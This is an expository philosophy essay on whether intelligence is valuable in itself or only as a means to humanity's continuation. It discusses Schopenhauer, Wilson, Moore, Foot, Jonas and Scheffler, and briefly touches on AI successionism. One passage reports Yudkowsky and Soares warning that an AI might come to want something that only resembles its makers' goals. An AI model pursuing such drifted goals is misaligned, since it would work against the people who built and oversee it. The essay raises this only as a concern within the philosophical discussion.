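# Whether intelligence is valuable in itself or only because it helps humanity continue

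## What the question asks

Whether intelligence is valuable in itself is a question in ethics that draws heavily on the philosophy of biology. One view is that intelligence evolved to serve survival and reproduction, and that thought and technology deserve support only as far as they help the human species continue. The opposing view is that intelligence is worth having for its own sake, in humans or machines. The part of the dispute about machines is recent, but other parts are ancient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) cites Plato's *Philebus*, in which one speaker defends pleasure as the highest good and Socrates replies that pleasure is better when intelligence accompanies it.

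Intelligence here means the capacity to learn, reason and solve new problems across many kinds of situation. A bat's echolocation does not qualify, because it solves only one kind of problem. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) reviews the main definitions researchers use, which are more exact: a general factor that psychologists infer from scores on mental tests, an agent's capacity to achieve goals in diverse environments, and the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Klotz prefers to treat intelligence as a judgement about how a system copes with a particular situation, rather than as a property of the system. More important for the question of worth, none of these definitions mentions consciousness, so a system might be intelligent without having any experiences.

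### Means and ends

Suppose a woman runs three mornings a week for her health. If asked why health is good, she might say that it lets her work, or that being healthy is just a good way to be. Something has *instrumental value* if it is good because of what it brings about, as running is when it leads to health. It has *final value* if it is good for its own sake, as health is if it is good whatever it leads to. Most people use "valuable in itself" to mean final value. One thing can have both kinds of value, as running does if it is also worth loving for what it is.

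Instrumental value comes from the end that something serves. Suppose a woman runs only for her health. If a pill made her just as healthy, the world would lose nothing of value when she stopped running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry generalizes this: a shorter route to the same end leaves the total value in the world unchanged. So if intelligence is valuable only as a means to humanity's continuation, a humanity that lasted just as long without thinking would have lost nothing of value. Some people find that absurd and others find it plainly true, and their reaction is a fair guide to which view they start with.

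The continuity view must also say whether humanity's continuation is good for its own sake or because of something it makes possible. The philosopher William Frankena's unusually full list of things that people have thought good in themselves includes candidates for both views: "life, consciousness, and activity" near the top, and truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom further down. A defender of continuity who says that the future matters because future people will love, make and understand things is counting thinking among the things good in themselves. The opposing view is also ambiguous. Frankena's list includes understanding and wisdom, which intelligence attains, but not the capacity itself. Someone who calls intelligence valuable in itself may mean the capacity, its exercise or the understanding it reaches, and an argument for one of these does not automatically cover the others.

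A few philosophers think the distinction is misguided. John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, so nobody can draw up a timeless list of ends. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that everything valuable gets its value from something else. One of his reasons was that nobody could ever know that a thing had final value. The encyclopedia's reply, that something might have final value even if nobody could know it, seems right.

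### Origin, function and worth

People who say that intelligence "is for survival" may mean that it arose because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce, that this help is its biological function, or that it is valuable only because of this help. Only the third is a claim about value.

The claim about the origin of intelligence is ordinary Darwinism. In the magazine essay *Against Nature* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that the mind is a product of the brain, and that natural selection shaped the brain as it shaped every other complex organ. For example, sight helped animals avoid falling off cliffs. Pinker extends this account to a kind of intuitive engineering and science, which our ancestors needed to master tools and people now use to study the universe.

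A *biological function* is the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, as it favoured the heart for pumping blood. The definition has to exclude lucky side effects, such as noses holding up glasses. It also has to allow for functions that change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) uses feathers as the standard example. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then proved useful for keeping warm and later for flight, which is why selection now maintains them. A trait's present function can therefore differ from the reason it first spread. Intelligence might have a similar history. If it first spread because it helped people keep track of rivals, but selection later maintained it because it helped them make tools, its present function would be toolmaking.

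Some philosophers of biology don't define function by natural selection. Robert Cummins defines a part's function by what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, whatever the part's history. On this view, pumping is a function of the heart because it contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. The functions of reasoning could likewise include proving theorems, since people use reasoning to prove them. The claim that the function of intelligence is survival is therefore open to argument within biology, apart from any question about its worth.

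A trait's function also doesn't settle its worth. A short-sighted person has every reason to be glad that noses hold up glasses, whether or not that is their function. People overlook this distinction partly because talk of function includes a standard. A heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning, which sounds as if it has failed to do what it *ought* to do. But this standard only determines whether a heart is doing a heart's job, not whether the job is worth doing or whether the heart might also serve some better purpose. Klotz also distinguishes a trait's survival value from its moral value.

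Pinker shows that a person can accept the first two claims and be indifferent to the third. He describes himself as happily and voluntarily childless, and the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes* includes his joke that if his genes object, "they can go jump in the lake." There is no contradiction in this position. Moving from what selection favoured to what is worth having requires a connecting premise that biology does not supply.

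### Children, genes and the species

"Survival and reproduction" can refer to a person having children, to the spread of that person's genes, or to *species continuity*, the continued existence of humanity through new generations. These often happen together, so people treat them as the same, but one can happen without another.

Biologists call the individual side *fitness*, meaning an organism's expected success in leaving descendants or copies of its genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, philosophers of biology widely treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fit organism may have no offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break. Fitness also isn't a simple count of offspring. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years.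 Both average two a year, but over each pair of years the first line multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the second by only three (1 × 3), so the first line's lead keeps growing.

Genes can also spread without their bearer reproducing. A worker bee that stings an invader tears its own body apart. Pinker explains that this once puzzled biologists because they misunderstood what bodies are for. Genes for barbed stingers spread because the queen, whom the dying worker protects, carries copies of them.

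Natural selection adapts individuals, and it adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys whatever the group gained by cooperating. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on why single-celled parasites sometimes kill themselves, treats the idea that traits evolve for the good of the species as a mistake that biologists overturned decades ago but that keeps coming back.

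Selection can even work against the species. In the extreme case, rising fitness among individual organisms drives their species to die out. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, lists several names biologists have given to this, including "evolutionary suicide" and "Darwinian extinction". In one model in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, a predator evolves a broader diet, which lets a competing species move in, and the predator then goes extinct. The same paper notes that this outcome occurs in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real populations, so it is unclear how common it is in nature. Even the possibility shows that fitness and species continuity are different things.

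Helping humanity continue is different from spreading one's own genes. Imagine a doctor with no children or close relatives who spends forty years treating sick children, thousands of whom grow up to have families. She has done more for the continuity of the species than almost any parent, without passing on her genes. Pinker mentions the opposite case in passing, a fertility doctor who inseminated his patients with his own semen. He spread his genes widely but presumably did little for humanity's continuation, since his patients were trying to have children anyway and another donor would have served.

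If biological function determined the value of intelligence, she would have wasted hers and he would have used his very well. Hardly anyone who cares about humanity's future wants that conclusion. The continuity view is therefore a moral view about humanity, and its defenders cannot take its standard directly from natural selection.

### How strong is the continuity view?

To separate stronger from weaker ways of tying the worth of intelligence to humanity's continuation, we also need to distinguish the *source* of a thing's value from a *condition* of it. The source is what makes the thing valuable. A condition must hold for the thing to be valuable, but is not the reason it is valuable.

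*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012), first published in 1983, separates two contrasts that philosophers had run together. One is between ends and means, and the other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from something else. Langton (2007) reports Korsgaard's complaint that moral philosophy had got into a mess by overlooking this. One of Korsgaard's examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which a cook may treasure for its own sake, but only as long as it can be used for cooking. People value such luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness", which means that the pan has to be useful, even though its usefulness need not be what the cook admires.

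Intelligence could be like the pan, or it could be like the running. Consider a mathematician who proves a theorem with no known application.

On the *source version* of the continuity view, intelligence gets all its worth from helping humanity continue. The theorem is worth something only if proving it, or keeping up the habits of mind that lead to such proofs, helps humanity last. Someone who holds this view might still fund a good deal of mathematics with no known use, because some such mathematics has later turned out to be useful. But a theorem that was certain never to help anybody survive, even indirectly, would be worth nothing.

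On the *condition version*, the theorem is worth proving for its own sake, provided that humanity has a future. If the mathematician were the last person alive, the proof would be as elegant as before, but on this view it would have no worth, because nobody would come after. This claim is much bolder than the truism that an extinct species does no mathematics. Klotz calls persistence a "precondition" of every other kind of success, because a species that has died out cannot add to its achievements. That is true, but it does not reduce the value of what the species has already achieved. Defenders of the condition version must also show that thinking done now loses its worth if no later generations follow.

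Under the *limit version*, intellectual and technical work must not endanger humanity's continuation, wherever the worth of intelligence comes from. The last mathematician may prove what she likes, but a laboratory may not run an experiment that carries a real chance of ending the human race, however much the staff would learn from it. A great deal of powerful research carries some tiny risk, and a rule against all risk would forbid nearly all of it, so a holder of this version must say how much risk is too much and whether the limit is absolute. Klotz asks whether goods such as understanding outweigh the risks to human existence, which treats the matter as a trade-off, whereas a strict limit would rule out such risks whatever the benefits.

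Someone who accepts the source version more or less has to accept the condition and limit versions too. If all the worth of intelligence comes from helping humanity continue, then intelligence has no worth where humanity has no future, and work that threatens that future is worse than useless. The reverse does not follow. Evidence that some technology could end humanity is a good argument for a limit, but it does not support the claim that survival is the only point of thinking. A person who values understanding for its own sake can accept the limit without giving up that view, and has her own reason to accept it, since extinction would end human understanding. The serious disagreement is over the source and condition versions.

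### Human minds and artificial ones

The opposing view also has two parts. The first is that human intelligence has final value, and the second is that artificial intelligence has it too, or would if the systems were good enough. A person may accept the first part without the second. She may think that grasping a proof is worth something even if nobody ever uses it, but doubt that a program that prints the same proof has achieved anything of that kind. Perhaps she doubts that the program has experiences, or what she values is reasoning as part of a human life.

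If she excludes machines, however, she must explain why. The definition of intelligence doesn't require a brain, a body or a particular ancestry. If the capacity to learn, reason and solve new problems were enough for final value, any machine with that capacity would have final value too. She must therefore hold that final value depends on something more than intelligence, and she must say what it is and whether it is the source of the value or only a condition of it.

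Even if artificial minds have final value, that does not settle what should happen to humanity. Someone could value them for their own sake and still want them to exist alongside people. The view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity, often called *AI successionism*, needs a separate argument.

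## The argument that the mind exists for survival and reproduction

Much of the appeal of the continuity view comes from the claim that minds exist for survival and reproduction. Schopenhauer (1909) made that claim before Darwin did, in *The World as Will and Idea*. The 1909 date is for an English edition, and the German volume came out in 1844, fifteen years before *On the Origin of Species*.

### Schopenhauer on the intellect and genius

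Schopenhauer held that everything in nature is at bottom *will*, a blind, unconscious striving to exist, and that thinking appears later, to serve it. A plant can live without knowing about anything outside itself, but an animal has to find its food, so it needs at least a dim picture of its surroundings. More complicated animals have more complicated wants, and they need sharper pictures to satisfy them. Human beings have little strength and no natural weapons or covering, and their intellect makes up for this because they can use it for almost any purpose. But Schopenhauer thought its goal was the same as in other animals, "nourishment and propagation".

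Schopenhauer's account lacks a biological mechanism. He says nature produces the brain because animals need one, whereas Darwin could explain how useful organs develop without anything foreseeing the need. Schopenhauer's more interesting claim is that a more accurate picture takes more attention, and that eventually the thinker must forget for a moment what he wants from the thing he is looking at. A hunter who badly wants the shape in the grass to be a deer is likely to misjudge it. A mind that exists because it is useful therefore develops a capacity to look at things without wanting anything from them.

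Schopenhauer holds that most people put this capacity to use in serving their wants. A few have far more intellect than their wants require, and the surplus is free to operate independently of them. He calls this genius, "an intellect which has become untrue to its destination". He compares ordinary people to puppets whose intellects are the wires, and the genius to a living man in the same show who would gladly leave the stage for a while and watch from the boxes.

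Schopenhauer admits that genius has drawbacks. A genius in danger may be unable to stop noticing how picturesque the scene is. He attributes such failings to using the intellect for something it was not made for, but he ranks that use far above its original purpose. He says that works of music, philosophy, painting and poetry "alone exist for their own sake", and that their uselessness is their "patent of nobility". He compares a gifted mind doing merely useful work to a costly painted vase used as a kitchen pot. Korsgaard uses a similar image but reverses the values, with a cook who treasures an enamelled frying pan only while it can still be used for cooking.

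Schopenhauer, an early and thorough defender of the claim that the intellect exists for survival and reproduction, denied that its value lies only in serving those ends. Pinker also separates the two claims, and doesn't think he has to do what would spread his genes. Schopenhauer went further and thought the intellect was at its best when it wasn't serving the will. This view was easier for him to hold because he had a low opinion of what the will wants and admired people who had given up the will to live. But a reader who is fonder of life can separate the two claims just as easily, since we can know what the intellect was originally for without knowing what to do with it.

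### Wilson's survival device and Heylighen's thirsty animal

The best-known modern statement of this argument comes from Edward O. Wilson, the Harvard entomologist who founded sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. In a passage from *On Human Nature* (1978), reproduced by Today in Science History, he calls the human mind "a device for survival and reproduction" and reason one of its techniques. He adds that no species has a purpose beyond those its genetic history created.

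Wilson (1980), in *The Relation of Science to Theology*, contrasted scientific materialists, who hold that the brain is "solely a survival machine", with liberal theologians, who think that humanity has a final purpose. The materialists apply their view to poetry and religious ecstasy too. In their account, religious exaltation, for example, lets people merge their will with the tribe's for a time and helps them get through personal tragedy.

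The claim that the mind exists solely for survival and reproduction could mean that survival explains why the brain has the features it has, or that nothing a brain does matters except survival. Wilson's proposed test is to simulate the minds of other possible species, then check whether the peculiarities of human perception fit the environment in which the human brain evolved. A perfect fit would be good evidence for the explanation, but no evidence about whether anything besides survival matters.

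Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins by contrasting a river, which does nothing when it runs dry, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves out of food, water and energy, and they die if they stop. Biologists call this process *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Some things help it and others threaten it, and Heylighen takes that difference to be the origin of good and bad.

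In Heylighen's account, animals have internal stand-ins for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*. Animals that eat poisonous berries could be weeded out by dying, but an animal that finds the berries bitter spits them out and survives. Evolution adds such selectors in layers. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and foresight lets a cleverer animal avoid the thorn bush. In humans the upper layers include beliefs, methods of reasoning and social norms. Heylighen thinks that even our sense of beauty and fairness is partly rooted in very old instincts, and that knowledge and values evolved together because both served survival and growth.

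Heylighen concludes that present AI systems have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. They learn these preferences from human writing and feedback, and pursue goals that users set. A language model would stop if its electricity failed, but it would not have tried to prevent the failure. If he is right, thinking may never be good *for* such a system, because it has no life to protect. Its thinking could still be good for its own sake, as a painting can be worth having without benefiting the painting.

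The definition of value is the argument's weak point as a basis for conclusions about worth. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently chooses one option over another. That definition is reasonable for a theory of behaviour, but fully explaining why people prefer sugar to celery doesn't show that sugar is better. Heylighen himself doesn't treat survival as the final standard. He says that natural selection promotes selfishness, that humans can consciously set their own goals, and that moral reasoning can become more general and impartial. It would be odd to single these out for approval if fitness were the only standard.

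### From function to worth

Neither Wilson nor Heylighen sets out a full argument for the continuity view, but their claims suggest one:

1. Natural selection shaped human intelligence because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce.
2. So the biological function of intelligence is to help its bearers survive and reproduce.
3. The worth of a thing depends entirely on how well it performs its function.
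4. So the worth of intelligence depends entirely on how well it helps its bearers survive and reproduce.
5. Helping its bearers survive and reproduce amounts to helping humanity continue.
6. So the worth of intelligence depends entirely on how well it helps humanity continue.

Suppose we grant the biology. Worth first appears in the third statement, and nothing in the biology supports it.

The statement sounds plausible because it is roughly true of tools. A tin-opener that can't open tins is not worth much, but its worth comes from somebody wanting tins opened. Natural selection has no wants, so intelligence can't get its worth that way. Some traits that performed their function well are also very ugly. *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* (Kaufman, 2013) gives the example of racism. If hostility to outsiders once helped our ancestors survive, that would not make it morally good, as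 it would if worth depended entirely on function.

David Hume described this kind of gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morals move without warning from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be. He said that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers should explain how it could follow from claims of an entirely different kind. The claim that selection favoured intelligence because it helped people survive is about what is. It can be true even if the claim that people ought to use intelligence only for survival is false.

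In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore found the same mistake in the work of Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher who tried to connect ethics with evolution. Spencer often wrote as if more evolved conduct were better because it was more evolved. Moore thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" encouraged this mistake. It means only that whatever is best suited to surviving survives, but "fittest" can suggest being suited to some good purpose. The biologist T. H. Huxley had already pointed out that if the climate became cold enough, the fittest organisms might be lichens.

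Moore argued that "good" can't simply *mean* "helps the species last", because people can sensibly ask whether what helps the species last is good, even if they think the answer is yes. He applied the same test to every other natural property. Many later philosophers think he claimed too much for this test, since "Is water H₂O?" was also a sensible question, even though water is H₂O. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and someone who says that goodness is whatever helps a species last needs to offer something comparable. Even Spencer didn't really believe that goodness is whatever helps a species last, since he thought life was worth having only if it brought more pleasure than pain.

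Wilson knew Hume's objection, but by 1980 he thought it had lost much of its force, because ethics needs facts about human nature. He gave the example of the prohibition on incest. Children of incestuous unions suffer much more genetic disease, so relaxing the prohibition would do terrible harm. He also thought that some innate tendencies are rigid and others flexible, and that science could estimate how much suffering changing them would cause. This is a good argument for consulting biologists before redesigning a society, but it doesn't answer Hume. The example assumes that it is bad for children to be sick, which is easy to miss because nearly everybody accepts it.

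The microbiologist Bernard Davis replied to Wilson at the conference where Wilson gave the paper. In *The Importance of Human Individuality for Sociobiology*, Davis (1980) imagines having detailed knowledge of a person's brain. This knowledge might explain why she prefers one goal to another, but other people would not have to like her preference. Even people with identical goals come into conflict when they compete for the same resource, and brain science can't settle who should have it. Davis concludes that sociobiology "cannot even establish species survival as a cardinal value", though he adds that surely few people would question whether survival is desirable. In his view, biology can offer the conditional claim that if we are to survive as a social species, we must agree on some ethical standards.

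A defender of continuity might reply that few arguments in ethics work without a moral premise, and that she is happy to supply one. C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that nobody can get from "this will preserve society" to "do this" without adding that society ought to be preserved. If she adds that humanity's continuation is the only thing good for its own sake, her conclusion follows, but it no longer depends on evolution. It would follow just as well if intelligence were a gift from God or a lucky accident. Her opponents deny that continuation is the only such good, so the repaired argument will only persuade people who already agree with it.

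Lewis also considered the suggestion that no extra premise is needed, because people have an instinct to preserve the species. He asked why anyone should obey it. If we have another instinct to obey our instincts, we can ask why we should obey that one, and so on forever. Instincts also conflict, so telling people to obey instinct doesn't tell them which one to follow. If the instinct to preserve the species should take priority, the reason must come from something other than instinct. Wilson ran into a similar problem in *On Human Nature*. He saw that we have to choose among our innate drives using values that those drives produced, and called this a circle. He thought an exercise of will could break it, but he didn't explain how we would decide which drives to follow.

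The gap between function and worth doesn't favor the view that intelligence is valuable in itself. Someone who values understanding for its own sake presumably has an evolved curiosity, and an opponent might say that this curiosity leads her to mistake a useful habit for a noble one. Kaufman's comparison with mathematics is a good reply. The abilities we use in mathematics also evolved, and nobody concludes from this that numbers are fictions. Likewise, an evolved love of understanding might be a response to something worth loving, though its evolutionary origin doesn't show that it is.

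### From genes to the species

The argument has a second gap, between helping individuals survive and reproduce and helping humanity continue. Schopenhauer passed over this gap. He described a stork that let itself burn in its nest during a great fire in Delft rather than abandon chicks that could not yet fly, and took this as a sign that an animal's true being lies more in its species than in itself.

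A modern biologist would explain the stork's devotion to its chicks much as Pinker explains the bee's behaviour, since the chicks carry copies of their parent's genes. Selection would not favour the same devotion to a stranger's chicks, though they matter just as much to the future of storks.

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher gave an argument in 1930 that illustrates the difference with numbers. A herd in which fathers do nothing but mate would grow fastest with only a few males. Suppose it has 100 females and 10 males, and each female raises two young. Each of the 200 young has one father, so the males average 20 young each. While males are this scarce, a parent who has a son can expect ten times as many grandchildren as a parent who has a daughter. If sons and daughters take the same effort to raise, genes for having sons will spread until the sexes are equally common. The herd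 then grows more slowly because about half of it can't bear young, even though having sons gave parents more grandchildren along the way.

In *Comparative Social Theory*, Wilson (1979) argued that people value themselves most, their close relatives nearly as much, and others less and less as kinship and friendship fade, because selection acts mainly on individuals rather than on whole populations or species. He argued that people think a few generations ahead at most, so a danger that will take several hundred years to become dramatic doesn't trigger a revolution. He thought it takes an unusual amount of education and reflection to put a high value on distant generations.

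Thirty-six years earlier, Lewis, a Christian critic of evolutionary ethics, had said much the same as the founder of sociobiology. He found no instinct in himself to preserve the species. He thought people naturally have an impulse to protect their children and grandchildren, which weakens as they look further ahead. No parent guided by that impulse alone would set the claims of hypothetical descendants against those of the baby in the room. If they are right, serious concern for humanity's distant future comes mainly from reflection. The continuity view then depends on people using their minds for something that selection did not directly favour, rather as Schopenhauer's geniuses do.

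Wilson nevertheless tried to argue from concern for one's own genes to concern for the whole species. Sexual reproduction breaks up everyone's genes and mixes them with other people's. A child has half of a parent's genes, a grandchild has a quarter on average, and a descendant ten generations later has about 1/1,024 through any one line of descent. After hundreds of generations, Wilson says, much of humanity will be related to you to the same tiny degree. He concludes that "philanthropy is good biology". This might persuade someone who cares about her genes to be less partial towards her own line. But it gives no reason to someone who doesn't care about them, and by Wilson's own account, selection did not give people a strong concern for generations that remote.

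### Natural goodness

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), give the best reply to all this. They argue, without relying on evolutionary history, that living things come with standards of their own. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so shallow, feeble ones are bad roots, whatever anyone's taste. "Good" works here rather like "big" in "big mouse". We need to know what sort of thing we are talking about before we can apply either word, so we need to know how oaks live to know what good roots are.

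Foot distinguishes this from evolutionary biology. Like Cummins, she defines a trait's function by the part it plays in the life of the species now, not by its history. She would say that oaks would need good roots even if they had not evolved. She replies to Hume and Moore that a description of how a kind of creature lives already contains a standard for judging its members. Foot extends this to behaviour. She thinks a wolf that eats from the kill but never joins the hunt is defective, and in much the same way, a person who can't be trusted to keep a promise is defective as a human being.

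Hursthouse works out the standards in stages. We judge a plant by whether its parts and operations serve two ends, its own survival and the continuance of its species. For animals that can feel, we add a third end, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain. For social animals, we add a fourth, the good functioning of the group. Humans are social animals, so all four apply to us. This account supports the continuity view better than anything in Wilson, because it makes the continuance of the species a standard for judging human traits without deriving that standard from what selection favours.

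But helping humanity continue is only one of the four standards. A taste for conversation that makes life more enjoyable and helps a community run well counts as good on this scheme even if it doesn't help humanity continue. To conclude that intelligence is valuable only as far as it helps humanity continue, a defender would have to reject the other three ends, and nothing in the theory justifies that.

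Foot also denies that the role of reproduction in human life creates a duty to have children. She accepts that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, in the same sense that blindness is. But she argues that choosing to be childless is not therefore a defective choice, because human good differs from the good of plants and other animals. The demands of work, for example, may give someone a reason not to have a family. Much of the good of having children lies in the love and hopes of parents and the special role of grandparents, which oaks do not have.

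Hursthouse thinks that reason changes the pattern more deeply. Other animals can't consider whether to depart from their characteristic way of living. A male bear that ignores his cubs is not defective, because that is how male bears live. A human father who ignores his children can't use the same excuse, even if most fathers around him do likewise, because he can ask whether he has good reason to. In Hursthouse's view, the characteristic human way of living is a rational one, meaning any way of living that we can rightly see as good. The four ends still limit what she will count as a virtue. But her account now depends heavily on what we can rightly see as good, and we can't learn that from natural history alone.

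Hursthouse also considers whether reason adds a fifth end. One candidate is contemplation, the exercise of the theoretical intellect, which Aristotle thought the best activity. She leaves it out, remarking that even philosophers have hesitated to follow him. If contemplation were on the list of ends, thinking well would be part of human flourishing, so the dispute about the worth of intelligence is also a dispute within the theory of natural goodness about which ends to list.

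John McDowell's "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) raises a more basic problem by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. Wolves need to hunt together, and an ordinary wolf simply joins in. The rational wolf can ask why he should, since he might be able to idle through the hunt and still take his share of the meat. He knows that wolves need to cooperate, but that fact about wolves in general doesn't by itself give him a reason to join in. McDowell thinks that people learn to recognize reasons through their upbringing, which gives them a second nature, and that no description of their first nature could take its place. He does not conclude that ethics is an illusion.

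Foot would reply that recognizing certain reasons is part of reasoning well as a human being, so someone who sees no reason to keep her promises is not reasoning well. That may work for promises, but it works less well for a physicist who would rather spend her life on research than have children. She can agree that humanity needs new generations and still continue her research, because other people are having children. Foot herself would say that the physicist's choice need not be wrong.

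The case would be different if a whole generation chose to have no children. There would soon be no physicists, just as there would be no hunt if every wolf idled. Foot and Hursthouse could plausibly say that something had gone badly wrong with a people whose way of thinking left no room for children. Defenders of the continuity view can fairly cite this point, but it makes humanity's continuation only one part of human good, not the source of whatever the physicist's work is worth.

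### What people want instead of DNA

Some people would drop the claim about worth but still say that everyone is really trying to spread their genes, whatever they tell themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, argue against this in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, but if people really wanted to spread their genes, donors would pay the banks. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. People compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate sperm or eggs.

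Many people do want children, so Yudkowsky and Soares add a thought experiment in which a treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer in good health. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that lots of parents would be thrilled, and that the treatment would eventually become ubiquitous if it were cheap and reliable. In their view, people care about having children, families and fun, and DNA is just how children's bodies have worked so far.

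Heylighen's vicarious selectors help explain why. Our ancestors could not have wanted to spread their genes, because they did not know genes existed. Selection worked through things they could want, such as sex, sweet food and the company of their children. As long as those wants reliably led to descendants, it mattered little that nobody was aiming for descendants as such. Contraception exposed the difference by letting people have sex without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to warn that an AI might similarly end up wanting something that only resembles its makers' goals.

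The thought experiment is an untested prediction about parents, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a handful of people may really care about their genes. But falling birth rates and paid donors are enough evidence that what a desire evolved to do can differ from what the person wants. A person may think about prime numbers because she wants to know about them, even if her curiosity exists because curious people once left more descendants.

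None of this shows that the things people want are worth wanting. Hume's is-ought gap separates "people want fun" from "fun is good", just as it separates "selection favoured intelligence" from "intelligence should serve survival". The example also doesn't count against continuity as a moral aim. Children without DNA would still grow up and perhaps have children of their own, and the economist Robin Hanson would count even artificial minds among our descendants. A couple who gladly gave their daughter the treatment would show that they cared little about their genes, but they might still care more about having grandchildren than about any theorem.

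## The argument that thought and technology depend for their worth on future people

A defender of the continuity view might argue that we have a duty to make sure people come after us, or that much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody did. Neither argument depends on a claim about what brains evolved to do.

### Jonas's limit on technology

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty to ensure that humanity has a future. He thought earlier moral philosophers could ignore the distant future because people could do little to affect it. Modern technology gave people the power to ruin the earth for everyone who might come later, so Jonas thought ethics needed a new rule. In one version of it, we must act so that the effects of our actions are "not destructive of the future possibility" of genuine human life.

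Jonas saw that Immanuel Kant's test would not produce this rule. Kant asked whether a person could consistently want everybody to act on the same principle. A generation could, without contradiction, want to live splendidly and be the last one. Jonas answered that people may risk their own lives but not humanity's. Achilles was entitled to choose a short, glorious life over a long, quiet one, but no generation may make that choice for all the generations after it.

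It is hard to say who would be wronged if humanity ended, since people who never exist can't complain. Jonas accepted this, but he thought we still have a duty to make sure that people exist, even though we don't owe it to future individuals. His reason was that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do, so if they died out, there would be no responsibility left in the world. Jonas therefore wanted humanity to continue largely for the sake of something human minds can do, which puts him closer to the opposing view than his reputation as a critic of technology suggests.

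He thought that when humanity's existence is at stake, we should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. A statesman may risk his nation's existence to save it from something worse, but most new technology is meant to improve lives that are already bearable, and he thought no improvement justifies risking humanity's existence. This principle settles how much risk the limit version allows, but taken literally, it rules out any improvement that has even a remote chance of ending the human race.

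Jonas's rule still only limits what people may do. It permits a new telescope, which doesn't threaten human life, and he didn't add that a telescope is worthless unless it helps humanity last. He also wrote of *genuine* human life, so he would not have been satisfied if humanity survived but lived like contented cattle.

### Scheffler's two disasters

The argument that our work would lose its point without future people comes from Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012), a pair of lectures that became part of the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after our death.

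Scheffler thinks most people would be deeply dismayed by the asteroid, even though they wouldn't live to see it. Few would try to work out whether the end of all suffering made up for the end of all joy. He also thinks most would lose interest in a good deal of what they now do. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in sparing large numbers of people over many years. With the asteroid on its way, the cure might never come, and if it did, people would benefit from it only briefly. The same is true of much other science and technology, and of a lot of building and political reform.

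The cancer researcher may never have expected to live to see the cure. She was happy to work on something that would succeed only after her own death, but the prospect of everyone else's death discourages her. Her reaction therefore shows more than the trivial fact that people give up on goals they can't reach. Scheffler infers that in this respect the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

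Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship. Novelists and historians write with readers in mind, and those readers would not be around for long. He asks whether historians, theoretical physicists and anthropologists would all carry on as before, and says only that perhaps they would.

The asteroid would also kill everyone we love, so our horror might be about losing them. To remove this complication, Scheffler borrows the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody dies early but no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Most people in the novel sink into apathy, and an Oxford don finds that books, music and wine rarely give him pleasure any more. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture". He also suggests that trying to understand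 quantum mechanics might be less rewarding there, because we think of understanding as part of a good life, and we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations.

The gloom could have less flattering explanations. For example, the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that people would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots could keep them comfortable. They might also be disappointed because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He doubts this too, and thinks that people who had always known they were the last would lack confidence from the start. He readily admits that both replies are guesses about circumstances nobody has been in.

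Even if the guesses correctly describe what people would feel, people can be wrong about what is worthwhile. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three claims. The first is that we would care less about our activities if we lost confidence in humanity's future. The second is that the activities would be worth less if humanity had no future. The third is that we would no longer be justified in caring about them. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the first.

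Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being offering to cure the gloom people would feel if humanity had no future, either by restoring that future or by giving everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in it. Most of us would not think the two cures equally good, and would think the drugged people were mistaken to value their work. This suggests we already believe that the worth of our work depends on humanity actually having a future, not just on our confidence that it will.

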